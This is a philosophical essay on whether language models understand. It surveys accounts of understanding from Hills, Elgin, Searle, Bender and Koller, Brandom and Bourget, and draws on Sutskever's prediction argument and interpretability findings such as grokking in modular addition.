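Most accounts of understanding start from the idea that to understand something is to see how things are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge, which can be of a single fact. Someone who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing what causes rain. To understand why her coffee spilled, she has to connect the spill with something else, such as the knee that knocked the table.

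Understanding different things requires making different connections. Someone who understands a language connects its words with each other, with things, and with what speakers are trying to do. Understanding a subject such as chemistry involves connecting its laws with many substances and reactions. To understand a person, we connect what she does with what she wants and fears, and to understand why something happened, we connect it with its cause. Bengson, in *The Unity of Understanding*, adds the musician who understands her instrument and the mechanic who understands engines, and asks how these forms of understanding are related. Having one form doesn't guarantee having another. A fluent speaker of English may not understand contract law, and a psychologist who can explain grief in general may misread a grieving friend.

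Chen and colleagues sort theories of understanding into two families: *model-based accounts*, which define understanding as having the right internal structure, and *ability-based accounts*, which define it as being able to do the right things. Either kind of account can add a requirement about the system's history or conscious experience. Chen and colleagues don't argue for any one combination.

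### Having the right structure inside

The view that we understand why something happened when we know its cause goes back at least to Aristotle, according to Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief, and they disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that a model-based account of machines could require representations with causal or explanatory content, whether or not these are beliefs.

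Such accounts can explain why some understanding is deeper. On a view that Chen and colleagues trace to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a model that includes Newton's laws is deeper than one that includes only Kepler's, because we can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's.

Philosophers who agree that understanding involves grasping connections disagree about where those connections are. Suppose a chemist explains why a metal bar rusted. On one view, associated with Carl Hempel, she sees that a sentence about the rust follows from a law and some sentences about the bar and the damp air. On the rival view, she grasps a process in the world, in which water and oxygen act on iron. A language model trained only on text seems much better placed to grasp connections of the first kind, because its training data contains sentences about rust but no metal bars. However, people often grasp real connections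 through a representation, as a visitor learns the layout of Manhattan from a map, and text might serve a language model in the same way.

The hardest case for a model-based account is a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. A defender can reply that understanding also requires the encoded structure to guide behaviour successfully, but this makes the account partly ability-based, because success is now part of the definition.

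### Being able to do the right things

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a child who has learned from someone else that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows the cause but can't explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills lists six abilities, most of which this child lacks.

| Ability | In the case of the fire | The child |
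|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow an electrician's account of how a loose connection overheated | Probably not |
| Explain it in your own words | Describe how the heat reached the wall | No |
| Infer the result from the cause | Hear about the loose connection and conclude that a fire was likely | Only from memory |
| Do the same for a similar cause | Hear about a heater's frayed cord and conclude that it could start a fire | No |
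| Give the cause of the result | Hear that the house burned down and cite the wiring | Only from memory |
| Do the same for a similar result | See a scorched socket and suspect a loose connection | No |

The fourth and sixth abilities matter most here, because a memorised answer doesn't help with them. Current language models can do all six in conversation. Hills also requires the explanation to be true and the person to believe it, so a model meets her full account only if it has beliefs. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, reports that some philosophers deny that these abilities go beyond knowledge of facts.

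James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) emphasises the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone can predict storms from a falling barometer, but she doesn't understand them if she thinks that pushing the needle up would keep a storm away. To answer such questions correctly, she needs to know that low air pressure affects both the needle and the weather.

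According to the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is *intelligible* to them, meaning roughly that they have the skills to use it. One sign of this is that they can see what the theory implies without calculating. For example, someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases can see that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt's standard depends on the scientist and the period, since a theory that is intelligible to one generation may baffle another. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* contrasts this with J. D. Trout's view that understanding is an objective property of the person.

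Block's look-up machine is the hardest case for ability-based accounts. Within its maximum conversation length, the machine passes every verbal test that Hills, Woodward or de Regt could set. A defender of these accounts can accept that the machine understands, which most people find hard to believe, or require an ability that extends to conversations of any length. But people can't hold conversations of unlimited length either, so a defender who takes the second option must explain why human limits matter less.

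A more practical difficulty is that researchers observe performances and must infer abilities from them. Chen and colleagues ask whether EQUATION, if it predicts well in a vacuum, understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that errors can mislead us too, because something unrelated to an ability can prevent a system from showing it. Researchers who want to generalise beyond their tests therefore have a reason to look inside the system, even if they think understanding consists entirely of abilities.

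### Understanding as compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld combines the two approaches in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). Roughly, one person understands a thing better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. A child who has memorised the products of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 has stored thousands of facts, while one who has learned long multiplication has stored much less and can work out any of those products and others. The short representation fits the model-based intuition, and being able to generate information from it fits the ability-based one.

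A short representation of something is not enough to understand it. Someone who can recite E = mc² has a very compact piece of physics, but she can't derive anything from it without knowing what the letters stand for. Wei makes the related point that a useful compression has to keep enough information to support an explanation.

The history of physics contains a harder case. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits:

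λ = 364.5 × n² / (n² − 4).

Here λ is the wavelength in nanometres and n is a whole number greater than 2. The formula gives 656.1 for n = 3, 486.0 for n = 4, 433.9 for n = 5 and 410.1 for n = 6, all within about 0.2 nanometres of the measured lines. It also gives the positions of further lines. But nobody could explain why hydrogen emits these colours until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913.

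Balmer's formula is an excellent compression, so on Wilkenfeld's account Balmer understood something. He does seem to have understood the pattern of the lines better than someone with only a list of them. But he didn't understand why hydrogen produces the pattern, and he couldn't have said how the lines would change if the nucleus had twice the charge. A network that had found an equally good shortcut would be in a similar position. Compression therefore seems to be a better account of understanding a pattern than of understanding why it exists.

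### Does understanding have to be true?

Physics students learn that a block slides down a frictionless slope with acceleration a = g sin θ, where θ is the angle of the slope. Real slopes have friction, which changes the formula to a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ measures how much the surfaces resist sliding. At 30 degrees, the frictionless formula gives 4.9 metres per second squared. With μ = 0.02, a plausible value for steel on ice, the true figure is 4.7. With μ = 0.3, typical of wood on wood, it is 2.4, and a rubber block on dry concrete doesn't slide at all.

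Catherine Elgin argues in *Is Understanding Factive?* (2009) that false claims like this, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods", can be part of genuine understanding. Imagining a slope without friction makes it easier to see the role that gravity plays on real slopes, where friction obscures it. Elgin also gives the example of Copernicus, who thought that the planets' orbits were made up of circles. Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and later physicists corrected Kepler. Each seems to have understood the planets better than the last, although none had an entirely true theory.

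Her critics reply that whatever we understand from an idealisation, we understand through something true. The frictionless formula correctly omits the block's mass, because the mass cancels out with friction too. A steeper slope also gives a greater acceleration in both formulas. Strevens interprets the idealisation itself as a way of stating the truth that friction makes no difference to what we want to explain. This interpretation works well for steel on ice, and it also explains why nobody should use the frictionless slope to understand the rubber block.

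Copernicus was right that the planets go round the Sun but wrong about the details. The critics can still credit him with understanding if they require only a theory's central claims to be true. On this moderate view, Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, predicted the planets' positions fairly well but gave little understanding of why they move as they do.

Some idealisations are harder to divide into a true part and a harmless false part. In the standard theory of how water boils, the sudden change from liquid to gas appears in the equations only if the number of molecules is infinite. The critics can correctly reply that a kettle contains so many molecules that it behaves almost exactly as an infinite amount of water would. But they would then be accepting "close enough to the truth for the purpose" in place of "true", which is near Elgin's position. Both sides agree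 that a wildly false theory gives no understanding of the world.

A person can be wrong about much less and still understand why a single event happened. If lightning caused a house fire, someone who blames the wiring doesn't understand why the house burned down, even if she can explain electrical faults well.

We therefore can't tell whether a model understands a subject just from finding falsehoods in it. If a network treated every planet's orbit as a perfect circle, we would also need to know which questions we want it to answer and how far the error distorts those answers. Wei similarly points out that we apply different standards of understanding to different people. A teacher may say that a child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun if she can give a simple story about gravity, but an astrophysics professor would not accept that story from a student.

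### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions, and passes back other characters. The instructions are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's.

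We can set out his argument in four steps:

1. If running the right program is enough to understand Chinese, then anyone who runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the right program.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the right program is not enough to understand Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls this the narrow conclusion. That conclusion allows that a computer might understand Chinese because of something other than its program, such as its connections to the world. Searle also drew the broader conclusion that human minds are not computational systems and must come from biological processes. His premises were that programs work only with *syntax*, the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, that minds have *semantics*, or meaning, and that syntax alone can't produce semantics. The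 room is supposed to make the last premise obvious.

The second step requires us to imagine more than it seems to. To produce one token, even a small model such as Llama-3-8B uses each of its eight billion weights in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A person who did one of these operations every second would need about 500 years to produce a single token. This is a reason to distrust our impression of what would be going on in the room, though it doesn't make the second step false, since Searle needs only a possible case.

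According to the *systems reply*, Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of Searle, the instructions and his notes may, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single neuron in their brain does. Chen and colleagues likewise allow that a *distributed system*, such as a person and a language model working together, could understand something that neither understands alone.

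Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. His critics responded that he might be running a second mind without being aware of it. In the same way, a computer can run a program that imitates another computer, and the imitation can contain files that the first computer's own programs can't open. Searle found this absurd. But he needed an argument to get from "Searle doesn't understand" to "nothing in Searle understands", and the only one he offered was the premise that syntax can't produce semantics, which the room was supposed to support.

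The *robot reply* is that the room lacks contact with the world. If we put the computer into a robot with cameras and arms, actual hamburgers will trigger its symbol for "hamburger". Searle objected that the cameras' signals would reach him as more symbols, so he could steer the robot towards a hamburger without knowing it. He also noted that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbol manipulation alone is not enough for understanding.

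The robot reply can survive this objection if the symbols don't get their meaning from Searle's own knowledge. Informational and selection theories of content hold that a state can be about hamburgers because of how it responds to them or what it was selected for, even if no part of the system is aware of this. So the Chinese Room is much more persuasive to people who already think that meaning must be apparent to someone.

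### Where the meaning comes from

The robot reply is an example of a requirement about history, or *etiology*. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a system that sorts photographs and labels one of them "class 949". We could test how accurately the system sorts, or identify which features of the image lead to this label. To find out that the label means strawberries, we can ask what was in the training photographs and what the people who labelled them had in mind.

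The connection can be indirect. None of us has met Napoleon, but we can talk about him because we learned his name from people who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to him. Some philosophers argue that a language model joins this chain when developers train it on our texts. Others deny this because the model lacks perception or doesn't intend to communicate.

Whether a system understands something might depend on its history, even if a different history would have left it in the same state. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, through many conversations. Another patient, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. One might say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B., because it has never met her. Requiring this kind of history would distinguish two cases that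 no test of the system's abilities could, since the system would do just as well in its first session with Alex B.

Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) describes a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by pure chance creates an exact copy of Davidson. The copy goes home and talks to his friends in English, though it has never met anyone or learned a word. Davidson concluded that it doesn't mean anything by what it says. Many people find that hard to accept, because the copy could give a good lecture on philosophy.

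### From form to meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply a requirement of this kind to language models. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its *form*. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I.

Bender and Koller describe meaning as a relation between expressions and *communicative intents*, or what speakers want to achieve. On this account, to understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. They argue that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation, because its training data contains many expressions but no intents.

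"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with a very intelligent octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, and when the other person describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply with a vague compliment. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

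The octopus argument has not held up as a prediction about what language models can do. Current models give sensible advice about bears, partly because they learn from a large share of everything people have written, including a great deal about bears, while the octopus read only two people's messages. Bender and Koller can still say that a model gives good advice without meaning anything by it, but another test of its advice could no longer refute their claim.

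The step from "no examples of i" to "can't learn the relation" is also questionable, because the intents and the world they concern leave traces in the text. *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (Defays, 2026) describes how Thibaut Giraud asked a model trained only on text to draw a sheep in a simple graphics language. The drawing was recognisable, so the model had evidently learned from text how the parts of a sheep fit together. But its drawing was also text, and a person had to look at the result to recognise a sheep.

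Even a little contact with the world may contribute a lot to understanding. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from ancient Crete and Greece, in 1952 without a bilingual text. He worked out patterns in how the signs combine, then guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns. Those names helped him work out the sounds of other signs, and the language turned out to be Greek, which he could already read. The patterns alone would not have been enough, but they let him learn much more from the few names he had. Many current language models also learn from images or use tools that report on real events, so they are no longer limited to form in Bender and Koller's sense.

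### Giving and asking for reasons

Bender and Koller look for meaning in a connection between words and intents. The philosopher Robert Brandom looks for it in how people use words with each other. Someone who says that a vase is red commits herself to the claim that it is coloured. She can no longer say that it is green all over without contradicting herself, and others may ask her why she thinks it is red. We could train a parrot to squawk "red" at red things, but Brandom would deny that it understands the word, because it can't use "red" as a reason for anything.

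Philosophers call this view *inferentialism*, and it partly supports the claim that language models understand words. Unlike the parrot, they can generate statements that follow from "the vase is red", conflict with it or would support it. If understanding a word is just drawing the right inferences with it, current models understand a very large number of words.

Brandom's account also has a social side, which Fenoglio (2026) uses in *Asymmetric Communication* to argue against such claims. When a person makes a promise or a statement, others can hold her to it. A language model makes no such commitment. Its output can be useful, but only people decide whether it is correct, and only people are responsible for acting on it. Fenoglio attributes this to the model's position in society, so no improvement in its abilities would change it. Evidence from inside the model wouldn't help either, because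 even an accurate report of its own activations would be an effect of those activations, not a commitment the model has to defend.

Fenoglio's view is a good account of responsibility. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, we can't settle who is to blame by examining its activations. The view is less convincing as an account of understanding. If a community ignored everything a woman said and never held her to any of it, she would have no standing in its conversations, but she could still understand its language. Someone who accepts Fenoglio's view can reply that she learned the language as a participant, whereas a language model learned from participants' writing without ever being a participant. But this reply turns the social requirement into another requirement about history. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the standing it now lacks.

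### Does grasping require experience?

Many theories of understanding require a person to *grasp* an explanation, but few define grasping. *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget, 2015) compares two theories of grasping. On the inferential theory, we grasp a thought to the extent that we can reason and act on it appropriately. On the phenomenal theory, which Bourget prefers, grasping is a matter of conscious experience.

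The volume of the Sun is about 1.3 million times that of the Earth. Most people can learn this fact without taking it in, and Bourget suggests picturing a basketball next to an apple seed. The picture adds no information about the ratio, but it helps us grasp it better. No picture helps with the Sun's absolute volume, 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. We can calculate with that number and infer that the Sun is larger than a house, but the thought would feel the same if the exponent were 19. Similarly, Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who saw no colours, wrote that his knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour could not help him understand what colours are really like.

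Bourget also argues that the inferential theory can't account for how much a person grasps. Every statement has infinitely many consequences, and a person can infer only finitely many of them, so the proportion is always zero. If we instead count what she could infer with unlimited time and perfect logic, everyone grasps everything completely. Defenders of ability-based accounts could avoid the problem by not measuring understanding as a proportion. Hills's list requires a few kinds of inference about similar cases, which a teacher can test for.

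On Bourget's view, understanding depends on the thing itself, such as the relative size of the Sun, being present in experience. This is different from a feeling of having understood it, so the common objection to involving consciousness, that the feeling of understanding is unreliable, doesn't refute him. Hempel warned that a bad explanation can satisfy people, as conspiracy theories often do, and de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding. These are good reasons not to trust a sense of sudden insight.

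Mathematicians are a harder case for Bourget. They prove theorems about six-dimensional shapes, which nobody can picture, and they seem to understand these shapes very well. Bourget thinks such shapes are hard to grasp fully because they are hard to visualise. We could equally conclude that a person can understand something without grasping it in his sense. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, agrees with Bourget that grasping is a matter of conscious experience, and argues that it has no essential connection with justification. If so, grasping may be valuable, but an examiner doesn't look for it when testing a chemist's understanding.

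Experience may also be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that perhaps nobody can form an accurate model of love without having been in love. Understanding love would then mean having the model, and being in love would only be the way to get it. If a system could acquire the same model another way, it would understand love too.

According to Defays's summary, the philosopher David Chalmers separates three kinds of understanding rather than giving a single verdict. We can understand something by being able to explain it, by being able to use it, or by having the experience of understanding it. A language model could have the first two without the third. Defays concludes that understanding may not require consciousness.

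If all understanding requires experience, then "the model understands contract law" implies that the model is conscious. Neither exam results nor experiments on its activations could establish this without a reliable test for consciousness, and there is no generally accepted one. If someone says that a model doesn't understand contract law because it isn't conscious, that gives us no reason to expect mistakes in the contracts it writes.

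The claim that understanding requires conscious experience is more plausible for some subjects than for others. Understanding what red looks like, or what a friend is going through after a death, may well require having had certain experiences. It is much harder to see what experience a lawyer needs to understand a clause about late payment. A model without consciousness could then understand the clause but not a friend's grief.

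## Whether prediction and representation add up to understanding

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ilya Sutskever asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the next word is the name. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever concluded that the better a network predicts such words, the better it understands the text.

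Sutskever called text "a projection of the world". He argued that because the world leaves traces in what people write, a network that predicts text very well has to learn a representation of whatever produced the text, and through that representation comes to understand it.

Text carries a lot of information about the world. Sutskever pointed out that networks trained only on text can rank red as more similar to orange than to blue. But text also loses information, much as a round shadow doesn't show whether a ball or a coin cast it. No network could recover from text a fact that didn't affect anything anyone wrote.

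A model may be able to predict the murderer's name without following the plot. If the novel has five suspects, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 2.3 bits on the name. A model that has learned that the culprit is often a likeable minor character might give the right name a probability of ½, which reduces the loss to 1 bit, without using any clues. If its training data included a plot summary, its loss might be close to zero. Only a test on many unpublished novels, by authors who avoid the usual tricks, would come close to requiring a model to solve the crime.

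Predicting the culprit's name also hardly affects a model's overall accuracy. A novel of 100,000 words has roughly 130,000 tokens, so going from a blind guess among five suspects to certainty lowers the average loss by less than 0.00002 bits per token. Sutskever said that GPT-4 predicted the next word better than earlier models and therefore understood more. But the improvement could have come from almost anything in the text, including spelling and style.

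Even if a network represents the plot, we need a reason to call that understanding. A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), Sutskever said that it is hard to define understanding for a neural network but easy to measure how well the network predicts the next word. He therefore called prediction the way to "operationalize" understanding, or make it measurable. An exam does the same for knowledge of a subject. Prediction may be a good measure of understanding, but we can't show that just by adopting it.

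Sutskever also argued that if artificial neurons are similar enough to biological ones, a large network that guesses words very well may work rather like a person speaking. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* calls a strong version of this comparison "extraordinarily dubious". Sutskever told the Stanford audience that a person can learn calculus from perhaps two textbooks and 200 exercises, while a network needs far more. People and networks learn so differently that they may well not learn the same thing.

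Understanding doesn't guarantee good predictions either. If a mystery writer reveals the decisive clue only after the murderer's name, a careful reader can understand everything up to that point and still guess wrong.

### Explaining and predicting

Philosophers of science were arguing about this long before language models existed. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explanations and predictions have the same logical form. In both, we derive a statement about an event from general laws and particular conditions. We call the derivation an explanation if we already know the event happened, and a prediction if we don't. If this *symmetry thesis* is right, anyone who can predict an event from laws has everything needed to explain it.

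The usual counterexample is a flagpole. When the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres tall casts a shadow of 10 / tan 40°, or 11.9 metres. We can also work backwards from the shadow to get the pole's height, which is 11.9 × tan 40°, or 10 metres. Both calculations are correct and use the same law. But the pole's height explains the length of the shadow, while the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. Hempel later accepted that it was an open question whether every good prediction could serve as an explanation.

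Hempel continued to believe that every good explanation could have served as a prediction. Michael Scriven's counterexample was paresis, a form of paralysis that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it, so a doctor could not have predicted it. Hempel answered that the explanation is incomplete until we know what distinguishes the patients who develop paresis from those who don't.

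Next-token prediction rewards a model for correctly calculating a flagpole's shadow from its height or its height from its shadow, and the loss doesn't mark either calculation as an explanation. However, people rarely write that a pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow. To predict their explanations well, a model has to learn that they explain the shadow by the pole's height, not the other way round. It might represent the causes, or it might pick up habits of wording. Unfamiliar questions would help us tell which, and we could ask, for example, what happens to a pole if someone shines a lamp on its shadow.

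Stephen Toulmin's *Foresight and Understanding* (1961) compares Babylonian astronomers with the Greek thinkers of Ionia. The Babylonians used records and arithmetic to predict events in the sky. Eclipses, for example, recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days, and a person can use this cycle without knowing what causes an eclipse. The Ionians had theories about what the heavenly bodies were but could predict very little. Toulmin concluded that the Babylonians could forecast without understanding, and that the central aim of science is to make sense of things. The network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law of force is in much the same position as the Babylonians.

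But the eclipse cycle is only good for one kind of prediction. We can't use it to work out what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away. If we count answers to such questions as predictions, predicting comes much closer to understanding. Sutskever's argument is more plausible for a model that can answer such questions than for one that only continues familiar sequences.

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 essay in The New York Times, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that systems like ChatGPT could describe and predict but not explain. If you hold an apple and open your hand, they wrote, you can predict that it will fall. To explain why it falls, you have to say that any such object would fall because of gravity, and what would happen otherwise.

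This claim has turned out to be wrong about what models can write. Current models explain why apples fall and can describe how one would fall on the Moon. They also correctly interpret "John is too stubborn to talk to", which the essay suggested they might get wrong, as meaning that there is no point in talking to John.

Another objection in the essay is that such models can learn languages that no human could. If so, a successful model may not help linguists explain why human languages are the way they are. That is an objection to using the model as a theory of language, but the model could still understand English.

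Researchers who build world models disagree in a similar way. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, contrasts those who want a world model mainly to interpret the present situation with those who want it mainly to predict. A video generator might show a ball rolling realistically behind a sofa but lose track of it once it is hidden, while another model might track the ball but draw it badly. The team puts understanding first and treats prediction mainly as a way to test and refine it.

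### Concepts, facts and principles

A better argument for understanding starts from what researchers have found inside networks. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take the common view that understanding means grasping connections. They look for internal structures that make these connections, and they describe three tiers of understanding.

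| Tier | What the network connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, some of which change | The bridge is in San Francisco; an Othello disc is now the opponent's |
| Principled | Many facts and the rule behind them | Thousands of sums follow from one way of adding |

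A network could store the fact about San Francisco as a connection in one of its feed-forward layers, so that when the pattern for the bridge is active, the layer adds the pattern for the city. Othello requires more, because every move changes the board. In the network trained on random games, the probability of the top-ranked move depended mostly on the discs that made it legal, while in a version trained on championship games, it also depended on discs far away. Beckmann and Queloz count this sensitivity to how the parts of a position relate to each other as a mark of understanding.

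Their main example of a principle comes from a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers *modulo 113*. In this kind of addition, the count starts again from 0 whenever it reaches 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, without telling it any rule.

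The network soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

To find out what had changed, they switched off different parts of the network at different points in training. At first, the network only memorised answers. Then it gradually formed a circuit that could calculate them, while still keeping the memorised answers. Finally, *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that favours compact solutions, removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on the new sums jumped only in this last phase.

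The circuit treats each number as a position on a circle. The number 55 is 175.2 degrees round, and 71 is 226.2 degrees round. Turning through both angles gives 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn and another 41.4 degrees, exactly where 13 is. The network combines the angles with two standard formulas:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(a + b − c), which is 1 if the angles match. On a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best one, so the network adds up scores from five circles that turn at different speeds. Suppose they turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the basic circle, and their scores count equally.

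| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score on the basic circle | Total on the five faster circles |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −2.0 |
| 29 | 0.630 | 2.6 |
| 70 | −1.000 | 0.5 |

No wrong answer gets a higher total than 29, so the correct answer now wins easily.

During this training, the network's representation changed without a matching change in its predictions. Its answers to the training sums were perfect when it had only memorised them and stayed perfect after it switched to the rule. Its answers to the other sums were still poor while the circuit was forming. Someone who watched only the answers would have missed the change on the training sums and noticed it late on the others.

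Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for understanding why something is so. The trigonometry it uses is correct, it unifies thousands of facts in less space than a list would take, and it works for new sums. The case for understanding is very strong if understanding consists in having the right internal structure, but weaker if it also requires the abilities on Alison Hills's list, because this network can't follow or give an explanation.

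Large language models are messier, and Beckmann and Queloz call them a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and vary greatly in quality. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digits, and arrived at 95. Researchers also found a circuit that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms can outweigh it when the premises are absurd. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument whose conclusion is that some apples are institutions.

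A model can have the right mechanism and still give the wrong answer, or reach the right answer through a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success doesn't justify trusting a model as we would trust a person who relies on a few well-understood principles.

### When a world model may not be enough

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that a system could have a world model that tracks every state of something and how the states change, and still not understand it. They don't claim that AI systems are incapable of understanding.

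Their first example is a domino computer that Douglas Hofstadter described in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Each domino pops back up a moment after it falls, so chains of them can carry signals repeatedly. To find out whether 641 is prime, you place 641 dominoes in a row and knock over the first. Other chains then test whether 641 divides evenly by 2, 3, 5 and so on. If it does, dominoes fall in a section called the divisor stretch.

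When the input is 641 dominoes, the stretch that would fall if the machine found a divisor stays standing. A world model that tracks each domino can be used to explain that one of them didn't fall because its neighbour didn't, and so on back through the machine. A better explanation is that 641 is prime. This also applies to 643, another prime, and to a machine with a different layout or one made of transistors. The domino-tracking model could simulate each of those cases correctly, but tracking dominoes gives no reason to expect the same result in all of them.

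Henri Poincaré wrote that some readers believe they understand a mathematical proof once they have checked every step, but that most also want to know why the steps come in that order. The steps seem "engendered by caprice" to these readers until they know.

Don Zagier's one-sentence proof, published in 1990, illustrates this well. The theorem is that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For 13, the proof looks at the positive whole-number solutions (x, y, z) of

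x² + 4yz = 13.

The equation x² + 4yz = 13 has three solutions in positive integers, (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A complicated rule pairs the second solution with the third and leaves the first unchanged, which proves that the number of solutions is odd. A much simpler rule swaps y and z. Because the number of solutions is odd, the swap must also leave at least one unchanged, and here that is (3, 1, 1). Since y and z are equal in this solution, 13 = 3² + 4 × 1² = 3² + 2².

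The proof is easy to check, but it is much harder to see why anyone would think of x² + 4yz, or where the complicated rule came from. Gupta and Pruthi borrow Jeremy Avigad's list of what someone who understands a proof can do, such as pick out the key step, say why a construction is natural and outline the proof. They argue that a world model that follows the proof line by line has none of these abilities.

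In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems, and proof checkers confirmed some of the proofs line by line. A proof checker only accepts or rejects each step, which Poincaré thought was not enough for understanding. The system that found the proof must have done more. Even with just ten options at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 steps, too many to try one by one, so the system must have had some guide to which steps were promising.

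So Poincaré's distinction can't show that a system that finds such proofs is merely verifying them. It leaves open whether the system is guided by an idea of the whole proof or by a large collection of rules about what tends to work next. Avigad's list suggests how to find out. We could ask the system to identify the key step, then give it a similar theorem for which that step fails and see whether it looks for a replacement in the right place. Poincaré's distinction still applies to people, since mathematicians can now be certain that a theorem is true before any of them understands its proof.

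Gupta and Pruthi's last example, from Karl Popper, is less convincing. In Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen, the electron can have only certain orbits and gives off light when it jumps to a lower one. A jump from the third orbit to the second gives off light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, the first line in Balmer's formula. Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why hydrogen emits such sharp lines. Popper held that someone who can picture the jumps but doesn't know why Bohr introduced them doesn't understand the theory as the solution to a problem.

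That seems right about the theory, but a student who knew nothing about the state of physics in 1913 could still use Bohr's model to understand, at least roughly, why hydrogen emits light at 656 nanometres. The example shows that a world model of the atom isn't enough to understand Bohr's theory, but understanding the theory is different from understanding the atom.

Supporters of the world-model view could reply to all three examples that a richer world model could contain what is missing. Besides the position of each domino, for example, it could have a state for "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can stand for anything, nothing could count against the world-model view, because its supporters could always add another state. The supporters' account of understanding would also be circular, since they would have put the understanding into the states.

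This is a fair objection to someone who adds the state only after hearing about the dominoes. But a researcher could first predict that a particular network will represent primality, then train it on many domino machines, look for activations that separate primes from other numbers, and check whether changing them changes the network's prediction for every layout. She might find nothing, so the claim could fail. The modular-addition circuit also shows that networks can contain abstract structure that nobody added to save a theory.

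However, the reply makes "has a world model" less informative. If the term covers both a record of fallen dominoes and a grasp of why they fell, a researcher who finds a world model still has to say which it is before concluding that the network understands.

### Models that define a concept and misapply it

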